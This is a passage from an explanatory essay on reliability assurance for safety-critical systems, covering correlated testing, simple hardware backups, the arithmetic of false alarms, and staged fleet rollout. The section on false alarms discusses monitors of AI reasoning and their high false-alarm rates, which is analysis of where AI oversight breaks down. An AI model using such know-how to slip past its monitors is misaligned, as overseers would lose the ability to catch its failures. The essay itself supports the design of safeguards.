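More testing can even reduce confidence. These calculations treat trials as independent, but failures often come in clusters, so a long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that without enough prior confidence, testing is futile once the assessor doubts that trials are independent. Good results raise confidence at first but later lower it, because a very long run without failures begins to seem more likely to come from an unreliable system in a calm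 period than from a reliable one.

### A simple safeguard beside a complex system

An authority can avoid having to fully understand a complex system by adding a simple backup. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler backup wired in hardware. Either can shut down the reactor. The backup was simple enough that someone could reasonably claim it had no faults, which nobody could plausibly claim about the main system.

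Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, calculated an upper limit on the chance that a complex system and its simple backup both fail. Suppose the complex system fails on a fraction a of the occasions that need it, and the backup has a probability b of containing any dangerous fault. They assume, pessimistically, that a faulty backup fails every time the complex system does. The chance that both fail is then at most a × b.

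Multiplying the failure probabilities of two complex systems would be wrong, because their failures tend to coincide. But whether the backup has a fault does not change from case to case, so a failure of the main system does not make a fault in the backup more likely. The assessor can measure a, the main system's probability of failure, by testing and estimate b, the probability that the backup has a fault, by inspection.

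Both systems may still depend on the same mistake, such as a wrong idea of what counts as an emergency. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate allowance for this. In their example, the main system fails once in 1,000 times, the backup has a 1% chance of a fault, and the allowance for shared causes is one in 100,000. The total is

0.00001 + (0.001 × 0.01) = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000.

By the 3/p rule, an authority could show that the main system fails less than once in 1,000 times with about 3,000 failure-free trials. Showing a failure rate below 2 in 100,000 by testing alone would take about 150,000. The rest of the assurance comes from inspecting a part small enough to check.

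Improving the two systems further soon stops helping. If a and b both fell to one in 10,000, the chance of both systems failing independently would be one in 100 million, but the total risk would still be about one in 100,000 because of the shared causes. Spending the money on questioning the assumptions that both systems share would do more good.

The approach also has uses outside nuclear power. A fixed limit on the Therac-25's beam or on Knight Capital's trading account would have been a safeguard of this kind. A language model used to check another model's reasoning is not, because it is too complex for anyone to claim that it has no dangerous faults. The approach is difficult to apply to cars. A simple device can brake when something solid is close, but many dangers in traffic are harder to recognise, and stopping is not always safe.

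### Ten thousand false alarms

A safeguard can also act when nothing is wrong, so people may weaken it. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines over Europe, then landed safely in Amsterdam. The tanks feeding those engines were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. A computer had been sending the right commands to the fuel pumps, but a fault blocked them. A separate device measured the fuel and could warn of low levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms.

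This problem gets worse as catastrophes get rarer. Suppose one decision in a million would be catastrophic, and a monitor flags 90% of catastrophic decisions and 1% of harmless ones. For every million decisions, it raises about 10,000 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so only about one alarm in 11,000 is real. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, checking the alarms from a million decisions takes more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

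Catching 99% of catastrophes instead of 90% would hardly change this. For one alarm in ten to be real, the monitor could raise false alarms on only about eight harmless decisions in a million. The monitors of written reasoning in the experiments described earlier had false-alarm rates of around 3% to 4%, or 30,000 to 40,000 per million. The arithmetic is the same whether a monitor reads reasoning or watches actions.

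A second monitor could check the first one's alarms. If it had the same accuracy and its errors were independent, about 100 false alarms would remain per million decisions, but the share of catastrophes caught would fall from 90% to 81%. If the two monitors' false alarms had a correlation of 0.3, about 3,000 would remain. A second monitor of a different kind would probably help more than a copy of the first.

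The monitor may still be worth using despite ten thousand false alarms. It breaks even when a catastrophe costs about 11,000 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $20 of somebody's time, the monitor is worth using against any disaster that costs more than about $220,000. That threshold is much higher if each alarm stops a car on a freeway or shuts down a hospital's computers.

It also assumes that people take later alarms as seriously as the first. The Therac-25's operators had learned to continue after a pause because pauses were so common. An automatic response that does little harm and is easy to undo, such as delaying a payment or holding back a command until someone reviews it, depends less on people's patience with alarms.

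### Which evidence to buy next

The first few realistic tests are almost always worth running, even for a system that inspectors believe to be perfect. Someone who is 99% confident that a program has no dangerous fault still doesn't know how badly it would behave if it had one. Bertolino and Strigini give two examples from space programmes that aimed for very high reliability. The first Space Shuttle software had a fault that gave it more than a one-in-100 chance of failing to synchronise when it started. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a fault that was certain to destroy the rocket, and a single realistic test would have exposed it.

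Each further test without a failure lowers the estimated risk by less than the one before. Testing is still the better choice for systems that will act only a few thousand times, or where a good simulator can easily reproduce the dangerous situations. It is also better at finding problems outside the program that inspectors read. If nobody knows what share of faults an inspection would catch, a modest test result may deserve more trust than an impressive explanation of how the program works.

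Inspection is a better use of effort than further testing when the system will act millions of times, its worst failure is too rare to wait for, and the part that matters is small enough to check. It is also better when every test would miss the same flaw, as with the asthma rule. The choice is less clear with today's language models, because inspecting them still depends on having the right test inputs.

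### Expanding a fleet in stages

An authority can approve a fleet in stages, allowing a few vehicles, waiting for evidence and then allowing more. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how large each stage can be. They work out how much further a system can operate before the chance of an accident in that period exceeds a chosen limit.

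The answer depends on the prior confidence that the system has no dangerous fault. If the authority wants a 95% chance of no accident during the next stage, the largest step is as follows:

| Prior confidence in no dangerous fault | Next stage, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 5 |

A fleet that has driven a million miles without an accident could drive 200,000 more in its next stage at the lowest of these levels, and 5 million more at the highest. With a prior confidence of 0.9, it would have a 94% chance of driving five times its past mileage without an accident, just short of the target. Inspection therefore determines how fast the fleet can grow, and the miles it then drives provide the evidence for the next step.

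These multiples are in miles, and a growing fleet covers the same distance in less time. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, a multiple of five in miles becomes only about 1.45 in time, so one year without an accident supports roughly another year and a half. Bishop and colleagues also consider a company that suddenly doubles production after five years, which cuts the period its record supports from 7.2 years to 5.8. A regulator could prevent such a drop by limiting how quickly the company adds cars.

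The method suits trucks in a mine or trains on a closed line better than cars on public roads. The trucks and trains have simpler surroundings, their software changes less often, and a small safety device may be able to recognise every serious danger. For ordinary cars, nobody can plausibly claim a high chance that the system is perfect. Bishop and colleagues suggest relying instead on confidence that the failure rate is very low, but this works only for a short early period unless engineers keep adding other evidence.

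Starting small limits the harm from a fault, but it does not make the early passengers safe. If the prior confidence is only a guess, the public bears the risk that it is wrong. Slow growth also cannot reveal a danger that has not yet occurred in the region, such as a widespread power cut.

In the basic version of the method, a single accident destroys the confidence the fleet has built up. A software update can have a similar effect, because the earlier miles count in full only if engineers can show that the new version is no less safe. If they cannot, the authority can introduce the update in a small part of the fleet first.
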